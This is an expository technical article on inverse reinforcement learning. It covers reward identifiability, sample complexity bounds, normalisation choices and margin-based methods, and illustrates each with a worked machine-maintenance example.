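# Recovering reward functions from demonstrations: sample complexity, margins and dependent data in inverse reinforcement learning

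## Background: sequential decisions, demonstrations and learning from samples

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from recorded behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. The working assumption is that the recorded agent, called the expert, acts to collect a high total reward over time. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts from a reward function and computes good behaviour.

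Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour to 1964, when the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked whether optimal control behaviour reveals the coefficients of a quadratic cost. Economists took up similar questions in the 1970s, trying to infer utility functions from observed choices.

Recovering a reward from demonstrations is useful because the reward can be hard to write down. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) give the example of highway driving. They can drive, but they doubt they could state the weights that trade following distance against speed and choice of lane. A recovered reward also lets an analyst plan a new policy when the environment changes. Behaviour cloning, which fits a policy to the expert's state-action pairs by supervised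 learning, instead produces a policy suited to the environment the expert worked in.

A demonstration, or trajectory, is one recorded sequence of states and actions. Sometimes demonstrations are plentiful. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) uses more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers over twelve weeks, divided into about 13,000 trips. More often, each demonstration takes an expert's time, so it matters whether a method needs fifty demonstrations or five thousand.

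### Markov decision processes, and a machine that wears out

A Markov decision process is the standard model of a task in which choices have later consequences. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward r(s,a), a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and the dynamics P(s′|s,a), which give the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier states or actions.

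A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. Its value from state s is the expected discounted sum of rewards,

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\pi\Big],$$

and Q^π(s,a) is the same sum when the agent takes action a first and follows π afterwards. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of the same reward now, and the weights over all time add up to 1/(1−γ) = 10. Some authors, among them Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, drop the discount and fix a horizon of T steps instead. The practical difference is smaller than it looks, because discounted trajectories also have to stop somewhere. Abbeel and Ng note that cutting them after log_γ(ε(1−γ)) steps changes the sum by at most ε when rewards lie between −1 and 1. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1 that is 44 steps.

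A small example illustrates the definitions. A machine is either good or worn, and at each step an engineer keeps it or replaces it. Keeping a good machine wears it out with probability 0.2, keeping a worn one leaves it worn, and replacing a machine always yields a good one. The discount factor is 0.9. The last column shows one possible reward, used only for illustration, which gives 1 for each step that begins with a good machine and subtracts 1 for each replacement.

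| State | Action | Next state | Illustrative reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | keep | good 0.8, worn 0.2 | 1 |
| good | replace | good | 0 |
| worn | keep | worn | 0 |
| worn | replace | good | −1 |

The occupancy measure of the policy "keep a good machine, replace a worn one" is how often it visits each state-action pair, here starting from a good machine and discounting later visits. Each visit to "good" leads to "worn" one step later with probability 0.2, so the discounted visits to "worn" are 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 times those to "good". The two add up to 10, which gives 8.47 for good-and-keep, 1.53 for worn-and-replace, and zero for the other pairs.

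Large problems need a more compact representation than a table of rewards, usually a linear function r = w·φ of a feature vector φ(s,a). The feature expectation μ(π) is the expected discounted sum of φ along the trajectories of policy π, so the policy's value is w·μ(π). For the machine, let the features be "the machine is good" and "the engineer replaces it". The policy above has μ = (8.47, 1.53), and with weights (1, −1) its value is 6.95. Never replacing gives μ = (3.57, 0) and a value of 3.57. An analyst with only n recorded trajectories estimates μ by averaging their discounted feature sums.

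### The inverse problem

Now delete the reward column. What remains is a Markov decision process without a reward, plus a record of what the engineer did. The inverse problem, as Ng and Russell (2000) posed it in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. In symbols, find r such that the expert's policy π satisfies

$$Q^\pi(s,\pi(s))\;\ge\;Q^\pi(s,a)\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a.$$

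For the machine, this means two inequalities must hold. Keeping it must be at least as good as replacing it when it is in good condition, and replacing it must be at least as good as keeping it when it is worn. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies both, which is the simplest indication that many rewards fit the same behaviour.

Ng and Russell distinguished two settings, and later work has kept the distinction. In the first, the analyst knows the entire policy, so the problem involves inequalities but no statistics. In the second, which they call more realistic, the analyst knows the policy only through a finite set of trajectories, which introduces sampling error.

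### Two models of the expert

Inferring rewards from actions requires an assumption about how the expert chooses actions given the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this the behavioural model and add that the true relation between human preferences and human behaviour is very complex. Most of the literature relies on two simple models.

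Ng and Russell assume that the expert is exactly optimal, taking an action with the highest Q-value in every state. A single logged "keep" on a worn machine therefore rules out every reward under which replacing it is strictly better. This constraint is strong and useful when the data are clean, but one wrong entry in the log can rule out the true reward.

The soft-optimal expert maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness: the temperature λ times the entropy of the action probabilities, summed over time with the same discount. (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour write β for this temperature.) Cao and colleagues derive the resulting policy,

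$$\pi(a|s)=\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\lambda}\Big),\qquad V(s)=\lambda\log\sum_{a}\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\lambda}\Big),$$

where Q and V now include the entropy bonus. Every action keeps some positive probability. A larger λ flattens the choice, and as λ goes to zero the policy returns to the exact maximiser.

A soft-optimal expert can make any mistake, but makes larger ones less often. The odds between two actions are the exponential of the difference in their Q-values divided by λ, so the frequency of a mistake falls exponentially with the long-run reward it loses. Under the illustrative reward, an otherwise optimal engineer loses 0.69 by replacing a good machine once and 0.53 by keeping a worn one for a step. Solving the equations above with λ = 0.5 gives an engineer who replaces a good machine 20% of the time and keeps a worn one 27% of the time. At λ = 0.1, these figures drop to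 about 0.1% and 0.5%.

This model is more forgiving than exact optimality, and Ziebart and colleagues chose a similar one (trajectories with higher reward are exponentially more likely) because they regarded their driving data as inherently noisy. It still allows only a narrow kind of error, because the same λ applies in every state and how often the expert makes a mistake depends only on how much value the mistake loses. An engineer who believes machines wear out twice as fast as they do, or who never inspects on Fridays, fits neither model. Abbeel and Ng assume less than either model does. Their expert is "trying (without necessarily succeeding)" to optimise a reward, and they correspondingly guarantee that the learner matches the expert's performance, not that it finds the reward.

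### Learning from samples

The loss ℓ(r;τ) measures how badly a candidate reward r accounts for a trajectory τ. Under the soft-optimal model, a natural choice is the negative log-probability of the recorded actions under r, summed over the steps. One "keep" on a worn machine then adds 1.3 to the loss when λ = 0.5 and 5.3 when λ = 0.1. Under exact optimality it adds infinity, which rules out r even if the "keep" was recorded by mistake.

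The population risk L(r) is the expected loss on a fresh trajectory from the expert, and it cannot be computed. The empirical risk is the average loss on the n observed trajectories, and empirical risk minimisation picks the candidate with the lowest empirical risk. With the log loss, this is maximum likelihood. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, remark that statistical learning has, to a first approximation, only this one algorithm, and that the theory is mostly about how well it performs.

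The usual measure is excess risk, which is L of the fitted candidate minus the lowest L in the class. Because it compares the fit only with the best available candidate, it can be tiny even when every candidate is poor. If some candidate in the class reproduces the expert exactly, the problem is realisable (or well specified). Foster and Rakhlin show that excess risk under the log loss then equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions, from the expert's choices to the fitted ones. If no candidate does so, the problem is misspecified, and low excess risk need not mean that this divergence is small.

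Concentration bounds are the basic tool for showing that a sample average is likely to be near its expectation. The best known is Hoeffding's inequality. If X₁, …, X_n are independent quantities between 0 and 1 with common mean m, the probability that their average misses m by ε or more is at most 2exp(−2nε²). *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) uses this bound to derive a sample size. With n = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) observations, the average is within ε of m with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = δ = 0.05, this requires 738 observations.

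The proof is short enough to show where independence comes in. For any s > 0,

$$\Pr\Big(\tfrac1n\sum_i X_i-m\ge\varepsilon\Big)\le e^{-sn\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_i e^{s(X_i-m)}\Big]=e^{-sn\varepsilon}\prod_i\mathbb{E}\big[e^{s(X_i-m)}\big]\le e^{-sn\varepsilon+ns^2/8}.$$

The first step is Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity rarely exceeds a large multiple of its mean). The last step uses the bound on each X, which lies in an interval of length 1. Setting s = 4ε gives exp(−2nε²), and including the other tail doubles this bound. The equality in the middle replaces the expectation of a product with a product of expectations, which relies on independence. In inverse reinforcement learning, the standard assumption is that whole trajectories are independent draws, so n counts trajectories. The N steps inside them are dependent, and how much information they provide has to be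 calculated separately.

In the engineer's problem, the discounted number of replacements lies between 0 and 10, so by Hoeffding's inequality 738 long trajectories are enough to estimate its mean to within 0.5 with 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range. Chebyshev's inequality uses the variance, which is about 0.42 under the keep-then-replace policy, and guarantees the same accuracy with 34 trajectories. However, an analyst seldom knows the variance beforehand. The numbers of demonstrations given in theorems are likewise sufficient, but sometimes far larger than necessary.

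All this applies to a single average, but empirical risk minimisation compares many candidates and selects the one with the lowest empirical risk, which may be low by chance. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) addresses this with the union bound, by which the probability that at least one candidate's average is far from its expected value is at most the sum of the individual probabilities. With M candidates and losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1, ln(2M/δ)/(2ε²) trajectories are enough to put every empirical risk within ε of its population risk with probability at least 1 − δ. The minimiser's excess risk is then at most 2ε, because its empirical risk may be up to ε below its population risk, and the best candidate's may be up to ε above.

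Reward weights are continuous, so M is infinite. We can instead count how many candidates suffice for every other candidate to be close to one of them. This is the covering number, and its logarithm is a common measure of the capacity of a class. Two weights, each between −1 and 1, need a grid of 20 × 20 = 400 points for every pair to be within 0.05 of a grid point in each coordinate. At ε = δ = 0.05, that raises the requirement from 738 trajectories to 1,937, plus a small allowance for rewards that fall between grid points. Each further feature multiplies the grid size by 20 but adds only about 600 trajectories. Estimating K feature averages takes even fewer trajectories, since the union bound then runs over K items instead of a grid; Ziebart and colleagues note that the error bound depends on K only through log K.

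Regularisation is a softer way to limit capacity. It adds a penalty to the empirical risk, such as a constant times the sum of the absolute weights, so that a feature gets a large weight only if this improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. Ziebart and colleagues cite a result of Dudík and Schapire showing that maximum-entropy fitting produces this penalty when one allows for uncertainty in the feature averages, and that the penalty on each weight grows with the uncertainty about that feature.

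How fast the error shrinks depends on the loss. For a general bounded loss and a finite class, Foster and Rakhlin give an excess risk of order √(log M / n), the slow rate. For square loss in the realisable case they give log M / n, the fast rate, and they get the same rate for maximum likelihood when they measure error by the squared Hellinger distance between distributions. Cutting the error tenfold takes a hundred times the data at the slow rate and ten times at the fast one. Curvature makes the fast rate possible because a candidate whose risk is close to the best one's also has similar losses on most examples, which reduces the noise in comparing the two. *Fast rates in statistical and online learning* (2015) gives conditions of this kind under which bounded losses reach 1/n.

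Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report that earlier guarantees for the excess risk in inverse reinforcement learning were no faster than 1/√n, and they prove a rate of 1/n for soft-optimal policies with linear rewards. However, they measure parameter error as a square. If the squared error shrinks like 1/n, the error in the weights themselves shrinks like 1/√n, so halving it still takes four times as many demonstrations.

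### The order of the choices

*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) begins with practical questions: who should demonstrate, how to record it, and which parts of the recording to imitate. Once an analyst has settled these and has an engineer's maintenance logs, the next step is to choose what to learn from them. Predicting what the engineer would do with a different machine requires the reward, or at least its consequences for other machines, but a policy is enough to run the same machine equally well. The choice of loss depends on this target and on how the engineer is likely to err. A sample count is meaningful only after these choices, because ε measures error in the chosen loss. The analyst must also decide how to count the data, since ten years of logs from a single machine may amount to one trajectory or to many. After fitting the reward,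 the analyst uses held-out logs to check whether it predicts the engineer's actions and whether the engineer's mistakes are rarer when they lose more reward. If the checks fail, or too many rewards pass them, the analyst needs more data, and a few logs from a machine that wears out at a different rate may help more than another thousand from the same machine.

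## Deciding what counts as recovering the reward

Even an analyst who knew exactly how often the engineer replaces good machines and how often worn ones could not determine the reward, because many rewards lead to the same policy. More demonstrations improve only the estimate of that policy. The analyst therefore has to decide which differences between rewards matter before asking how many demonstrations are needed.

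### Changes to the reward that leave no trace

The zero reward fits every exactly optimal expert, as it fitted the engineer earlier. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change which action has the highest Q-value.

Potential shaping is less obvious. Choose any function f of the state and add f(s) − γE[f(s′)] to r(s,a), where s′ is the next state. Along a trajectory the additions cancel in pairs:

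$$\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\big(f(s_t)-\gamma f(s_{t+1})\big)=f(s_0).$$

Every policy's value from a given starting state therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change. Adding a constant c to every reward is the special case f = c/(1−γ). Cao and colleagues credit the shaping result to Ng and co-authors (1999).

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out exactly what each kind of expert reveals when data are unlimited. Take an exactly optimal expert who uses every optimal action at least sometimes (this rules out the zero reward, unless the expert uses every action). The rewards that fit are those of the form

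$$r(s,a)=\Psi(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Psi(s')]-c(s,a),$$

where Ψ is any function of the state and the penalty c is zero for optimal actions and positive for all others. For the machine, that makes two free values of Ψ and two free penalties, so four free numbers for four unknown rewards. The logs only show which penalties are positive.

A soft-optimal expert reveals more about the reward than an optimal one, because how often the expert makes a mistake depends on how heavily the reward penalizes it. The zero reward would make the engineer choose at random, and doubling the reward would make mistakes rarer. But doubling the temperature λ as well would cancel that effect, so the demonstrations determine the reward's scale only if λ is known. Shaping the reward still leaves the expert's behavior unchanged, so demonstrations cannot be used to tell a reward from its shaped versions.

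### Every reward that fits a soft-optimal expert

The full set of compatible rewards follows from the soft-optimal policy in two lines. Taking logarithms of π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ) gives λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), and Q(s,a) is r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)]. Rearranging,

$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a|s)+V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

The analyst knows π, the dynamics, γ and λ, but not V. Cao and colleagues prove that V can be anything. For every function f of the state, the reward

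$$R_f(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a|s)+f(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[f(s')]$$

has π as its soft-optimal policy and f as its value function. To check this, put f in place of V in the soft Bellman equation. The terms in f(s′) cancel, leaving λ log Σ exp(log π(a|s) + f(s)/λ), which equals f(s) because the probabilities add up to 1. A separate argument shows that the equation has no other solution.

So there is one free number per state. Cao and colleagues also get this by counting. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |S||A| unknown rewards but only |S|(|A|−1) independent probabilities in the policy, which leaves |S| free numbers. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the result to general state and action spaces with a fixed horizon. In that setting, f may change from step to step, and the reward is also free on state-action pairs that the expert never visits.

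In this example, λ = 1 and an engineer replaces 10% of good machines and 80% of worn ones. Reward A sets f to zero, so its entries are the logarithms of the action probabilities. Reward B sets f(good) = 10 and f(worn) = 5. For keeping a good machine, B gives log 0.9 + 10 − 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5) = 1.80, and the other entries are calculated the same way.

| Reward | Good, keep | Good, replace | Worn, keep | Worn, replace |
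|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: f = (0, 0) | −0.11 | −2.30 | −1.61 | −0.22 |
| B: f = (10, 5) | 1.80 | −1.30 | −1.11 | −4.22 |

Both rewards reproduce the engineer's choices exactly but describe very different motives. Under B, a good machine earns money, a worn one loses some, and a replacement costs about 3.1 in either state. The engineer pays this because a good machine is worth 5 more than a worn one in the long run. Under A, the engineer ignores the future and simply dislikes replacing good machines and likes replacing worn ones. Cao and colleagues point out that one common form of maximum-entropy fitting tacitly assumes this kind of short-sighted expert.

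### When the machine wears out faster

Suppose the probability that a good machine wears out when kept rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and the engineer learns of the change and replans. Under A, the value function is zero in both states regardless of the dynamics, so the engineer still replaces 10% of good machines and 80% of worn ones.

The values have to be recomputed under B. Let d be the value of a good machine minus that of a worn one. The log-odds of replacing a good machine are −3.10 + 0.9 × 0.6 × d, because a good machine that is kept now wears out with probability 0.6. For a worn machine they are −3.11 + 0.9 × d. Solving the soft Bellman equations gives d = 3.72, down from 5, because a good machine wears out sooner than before. The log-odds are then −1.09 and 0.23, so the engineer replaces about 25% of good machines and 56% of worn ones.

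Shaping is harmless under the old dynamics but distorts the prediction here because R_f contains an average over next states, and B has the old wear rate built into that average. At a wear rate of 0.6, harmless shaping with the same f would have added 3.7 to the reward for keeping a good machine, but B adds only 1.9. In the new environment B therefore acts like A with an extra penalty of 1.8 for keeping a good machine. If the analyst had written the shaping term as f(s) − γf(s′), with the actual next state in place of the average, it would have adjusted to the new wear rate and the prediction would have stayed at 10% and 80%.

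Other choices of f give much more extreme predictions. As f(good) − f(worn) grows, the implied charge grows with it and the predicted share of good machines replaced approaches 100%, while the share approaches zero as the difference becomes very negative. The set of compatible rewards therefore puts no limit on how often the engineer will replace a good machine at the new wear rate.

### Fixing the reward of one action

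Economists study the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. In their model, the agent always takes the best action, but each action's reward includes a random shock that the analyst cannot see. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, explain that shocks from a Gumbel distribution give the same choice probabilities as the soft-optimal model with λ = 1. They add that econometricians usually want the exact reward so that they can simulate a change of policy, while researchers in inverse reinforcement learning often settle for some reward that fits.

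To get a single reward, econometricians assume they know the reward of one action in each state, called the anchor action. This gives one equation for the one unknown, f(s), in each state. Kang and colleagues restate Magnac and Thesmar's (2002) theorem that the reward is then unique in every state the expert reaches. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) treats the anchor as a special case of fixing a weighted average of the rewards in each state. Putting all the weight on one action gives an anchor, while equal weights and an average of zero make the rewards in each state sum to zero.

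An anchor of zero assumes that the anchor action earns the same in both states, and for the machine this assumption affects the predictions. If the analyst sets the reward for keeping to zero in both states, a worn machine that keeps running earns as much as a good one. The formula can then fit the observed replacements only with a reward of 6.22 for each worn machine replaced, which implies that the engineer wants machines to wear out. At the higher wear rate, the engineer is then predicted to replace 3% of good machines and 93% of worn ones, a change in the opposite direction from B. If the analyst instead sets the reward for replacing to zero, the predictions are 15% and 71%. The level of the anchor is irrelevant, since an anchor of 5 in both states would only add 5 to every reward.

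*Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) examines which predictions do not depend on such a choice. Predictions about added payments of a known size do not. If the engineer has to pay a fee of 1 for each replacement and the wear rate stays the same, every compatible reward gives the same prediction, that the engineer replaces about 4% of good machines and 74% of worn ones. Predictions about removing an action from the choice set do not depend on the choice of reward either. Predictions about a change in the dynamics generally do, and so do predictions about a proportional change in some reward, except under restrictive conditions.

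Their study of American farmland shows that this matters with real data. An earlier model of whether farmers plant crops had set some of the costs of switching land use to zero, for lack of a better option. Kalouptsidi and colleagues used farmland resale prices to measure the value function, which farmers' choices alone do not determine, and this evidence led them to reject the zeros. The old and new models predicted the same long-run response of land use to a lasting change in crop returns. However, they predicted different responses to a rise in the cost of replanting, similar to a fertiliser tax, and some of these were in opposite directions.

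Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, states the general condition that a quantity can be identified only if it takes the same value in all equivalent versions of the model. Percentage changes often fail this condition even when absolute changes meet it. When the machine starts out good, the replacement fee lowers the engineer's value by 1.91 under both A and B. This is 19% of the original value of 10 under B, but the percentage is undefined under A because the original value is zero.

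An analyst can also restrict the form of the reward. Suppose the reward depends only on whether the machine is good and whether the engineer replaces it, as in the two-feature model used earlier. Only weights of 2.90 and −3.09 then reproduce the engineer's behavior exactly. The resulting reward is nearly B plus a constant, and it gives B's prediction of 25% and 56%. This result depends mostly on the assumption that a replacement costs the same in both states, which a maintenance department could check against its invoices. Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that restrictions of this kind, if true, are enough to identify most of the changed-dynamics predictions in the literature they survey.

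### Letting a rule choose the reward

Without such knowledge, the analyst can still pick a reward by a fixed rule. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, choose the compatible reward with the smallest mean square,

$$f_{\mathrm{LS}}=\arg\min_f\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho}\big[R_f(s,a)^2\big],\qquad R_{\mathrm{LS}}=R_{f_{\mathrm{LS}}},$$

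where ρ gives the long-run share of steps that the expert spends on each state-action pair. The minimiser is unique. Geometrically, the rule takes λ log π and removes the part that shaping could have produced. This gives a statistician a definite target whose estimation error can be bounded, which "the reward" on its own is not. Belomestny and colleagues are careful to add that the rule selects a representative and does not remove the ambiguity.

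The function f is 3.55 for a good machine and 3.66 for a worn one. These values are almost equal, so the canonical reward is close to A plus a constant and gives the same prediction as A. The table compares this reward with those chosen by the other methods. All four rewards reproduce the engineer's choices at the old wear rate.

| How the analyst chooses | Good, keep | Good, replace | Worn, keep | Worn, replace | Replaced at wear 0.6 (good, worn) |
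|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping earns 0 | 0 | −1.23 | 0 | 6.22 | 3%, 93% |
| Replacing earns 0 | 2.57 | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 15%, 71% |
| Smallest mean square | 0.23 | −1.95 | −1.24 | 0.24 | 10%, 80% |
| Two features | 2.90 | −0.20 | 0 | −3.09 | 25%, 56% |

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, propose averaging over the compatible rewards. They sort existing methods into three groups: those that pick any compatible reward, those that minimise the loss under the worst compatible reward, and those that minimise the average loss under a prior distribution over rewards. They prefer the third because the first has often failed to generalise in experiments and the second can be too cautious. Averaging is also convenient because a policy's value is linear in the reward, so the policy with the smallest average loss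 is the best policy for the average reward, which they call the centroid.

The difficulty is choosing the prior. Lazzati and Metelli show that even a uniform distribution over all rewards between −1 and 1 can make some expert policies more probable than others before any data arrive. Their alternative bounds the value function and the advantages (Q minus V) instead of the reward, which gives every policy the same weight in the expert's environment. For a soft-optimal expert, f then ranges over a box centred on zero, so the terms in f average out and the centroid is reward A, log π(a|s), up to rescaling. For an exactly optimal expert, the centroid is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for the others in every state the expert visits.

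Both centroids reward an agent for repeating what the expert did. When Lazzati and Metelli reverse the arrow actions in simulations on a ten-by-ten grid, the resulting policies tend to repeat the expert's original moves. This is the wrong generalisation if the expert pressed "left" to reach something on the left. It is a reasonable default for someone who knows nothing else, but an analyst who knows that replacements cost money has information that the prior leaves out.

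### Matching the target to the use

Skalse and colleagues give a test for whether ambiguity matters. Any reward that fits the data is good enough for the intended use if, whenever two rewards would produce the same data, they would also give the same result in that use.

The easiest target to reach is a policy with a small performance gap in the expert's own environment. Rewards A and B differ only by shaping there, so an exact planner finds the same best policy under both, which is to keep a good machine and replace a worn one. This target is sometimes reachable under new dynamics as well. At a wear rate of 0.6, the exact planner's policy is still the same under A and B, even though the predicted frequencies for a soft-optimal engineer differ greatly. The plans differ only above a wear rate of about 0.82, where B makes it better to leave worn machines running.

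An analyst who wants to interpret the weights of a linear reward needs a different target, the parameters up to unidentifiable directions. If the machine has three features, good, worn and replaced, then raising the weights on good and worn by the same amount adds a constant to every reward and changes no behaviour. The data determine both the difference between those two weights and the weight on replaced, so a sensible error measure ignores equal shifts in the good and worn weights. Otherwise an estimator that recovers everything the data can determine could still have a large error.

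Recovering the feasible set, meaning all the rewards that fit, is the most honest goal, but the set can be too large to use by itself. Outside knowledge can shrink it. If the analyst is confident that a good machine was worth between 0 and 5 more than a worn one at the old wear rate, the predictions at the new rate narrow to between 10% and 25% of good machines and between 56% and 80% of worn ones. These ranges are narrow enough to be useful, and they show which fact about the machine would be worth finding out next.

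A reward that works under new dynamics is the hardest to recover, and it is harder still if rewards may depend on the next state. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for keeping a good machine, whatever happens next, and a second gives 2.25 if the machine stays good and −4 if it wears out. At a wear rate of 0.2, both average 1, so no demonstration can distinguish them. At 0.6, the first still averages 1 but the second averages −1.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities change, a reward that fits the old data perfectly can have any expected value in the new environment. Ruling out next-state rewards removes this problem but still leaves the function f free. To determine f, the analyst needs a restriction that happens to be true, a direct measurement of value such as a resale price, or demonstrations from a second environment that differs enough from the first.

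## Fitting a reward by margin

One way to avoid useless answers, such as the zero reward, is to look for a reward under which the expert's choices beat the alternatives by a clear margin. The earliest method compares single actions, and later ones compare whole policies or plans.

### Comparing actions state by state

Ng and Russell's first algorithm, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, uses rewards R(s) that depend only on the state. The current state's reward is then the same for every action, so, as Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives, an action is optimal when the next state it leads to has the highest expected value. Under the expert's policy π, the values are V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where P_π is the matrix of transition probabilities under π. Komanduru and Honorio, in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the condition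 as

$$F_{s,a}\cdot R\ge 0,\qquad F_{s,a}=\big(P_{\pi(s)}(s)-P_a(s)\big)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1},$$

for every state s and every action a that the expert does not take there. P_a(s) is the row of next-state probabilities. Each vector F depends only on the dynamics and the policy, so each gives one linear inequality in R.

To choose among the rewards that satisfy these inequalities, Ng and Russell use a linear program:

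$$\max_R\ \sum_s\min_{a\neq\pi(s)}F_{s,a}\cdot R\;-\;c\,\|R\|_1\quad\text{subject to } F_{s,a}\cdot R\ge0,\ |R(s)|\le R_{\max}.$$

The first term adds up the difference in value between the expert's action and the next-best action in each state. The second penalises the sum of absolute rewards, so that most states have a reward of zero.

Suppose an engineer replaces the machine at every step. The two vectors are (0.2, −0.2) for a good machine and (1, −1) for a worn one, with the entry for "good" listed first. The sum of the leads is 1.2 times the difference between the two rewards. If the analyst chooses a c below 1.2, the program sets the rewards to R_max and −R_max, and if c is above 1.2, it returns zero for both, which is useless as a reward.

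No reward that depends only on the state makes it strictly optimal for the engineer to keep a good machine and replace a worn one. The vectors for this policy are (−0.17, 0.17) and (0.85, −0.85), which point in opposite directions, so only equal rewards for the two states satisfy both inequalities. If a good machine earns more than a worn one, the engineer should replace both worn and good machines, because replacement prevents wear and costs nothing. The reward needs to include a cost of replacement, which depends on the action.

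### Comparing whole policies

Abbeel and Ng compare the expert with complete policies instead. They assume the reward is linear in k features, w·φ, so they need only the expert's feature expectation μ_E. Their algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy and repeats two steps. The first finds the weights w, of length at most 1, that maximize the margin t by which the expert's value exceeds that of every policy found so far. The second computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. The algorithm stops when t is at most ε.

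The first step solves the same problem as a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two groups of points. Here the groups are the expert's feature expectation and the feature expectations of the earlier policies. Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler version that replaces this optimisation with a projection onto a line.

The table shows the loop for the engineer who keeps a good machine and replaces a worn one, with the features "good" and "replaced". The engineer's feature expectation is (8.47, 1.53).

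| Round | Weights (good, replaced) | Margin t | Best policy for these weights | Its feature expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | none | never replace | (3.57, 0) |
| 1 | (0.95, 0.30) | 5.13 | always replace | (10, 10) |
| 2 | (0.84, −0.54) | 3.30 | keep good, replace worn | (8.47, 1.53) |

In round 1, the engineer has more good machines and makes more replacements than the starting policy, so both get positive weights. The resulting policy replaces machines far too often, so round 2 makes the weight on replacements negative. The margin in round 3 would be zero, so the loop stops.

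The loop may stop even though no single policy on the list matches the expert, so Abbeel and Ng mix the policies, drawing one at random at the start of each run and following it throughout. Some mixture has a feature expectation within ε of the expert's. For any true weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1, that mixture's value is therefore also within ε of the expert's.

### How many trajectories the comparison needs

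Now suppose the analyst estimates μ_E from n independent trajectories. The features lie between 0 and 1, so a trajectory's discounted feature sum, multiplied by 1 − γ, does too. Hoeffding's inequality for each feature and the union bound over all k features give

$$\Pr\Big(\max_i\,(1-\gamma)\,|\hat\mu_i-\mu_i|>\tau\Big)\le 2k\,e^{-2n\tau^2}.$$

Abbeel and Ng divide the allowed error in half. The loop may leave a distance of ε/2 between the learned policy and the estimate, and the estimate may be ε/2 away from the true μ_E. The length of a vector with k coordinates is at most √k times its largest coordinate, so an error of ε/(2√k) per feature is small enough. Substituting τ = (1−γ)ε/(2√k) and setting the right-hand side to δ gives

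$$n\;\ge\;\frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

For k = 10, ε = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, this is about 48,000 trajectories. An error of ε = 0.5 is 5% of the largest possible return, which is 10.

In Abbeel and Ng's experiments, the method needed far fewer trajectories than the formula gives. They tested it on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 blocks with one feature each, with γ = 0.99. For an error of 5% of the largest possible return, the formula gives about 400,000 trajectories, but the learned policies came close to the expert's performance after only a few. Copying the expert's action in every cell the expert had visited, and acting at random elsewhere, took many more.

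In their driving simulator, two minutes of demonstration were enough to imitate each of five driving styles, judged by eye with no true reward to measure against. A person picked the final policy from those the loop had produced. The weights mostly made sense. For example, collisions had a negative weight for the careful driver and a positive one for the driver who tried to hit other cars.

### A game against the worst reward

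Matching the expert's features also means matching the expert's mistakes. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, avoid this by assuming that the analyst knows the sign of each feature's effect. The weights are then non-negative and add up to 1, and the learner looks for the mixed policy ψ that does best relative to the expert under the least favourable weights:

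$$v^*=\max_\psi\min_w\ w\cdot\big(\mu(\psi)-\mu_E\big).$$

This is a zero-sum game between the learner and an adversary who chooses the reward. By the minimax theorem, v* does not change if the adversary moves first. The learner can then respond with an optimal policy for the chosen reward. That policy is at least as good as the expert's, so v* cannot be negative.

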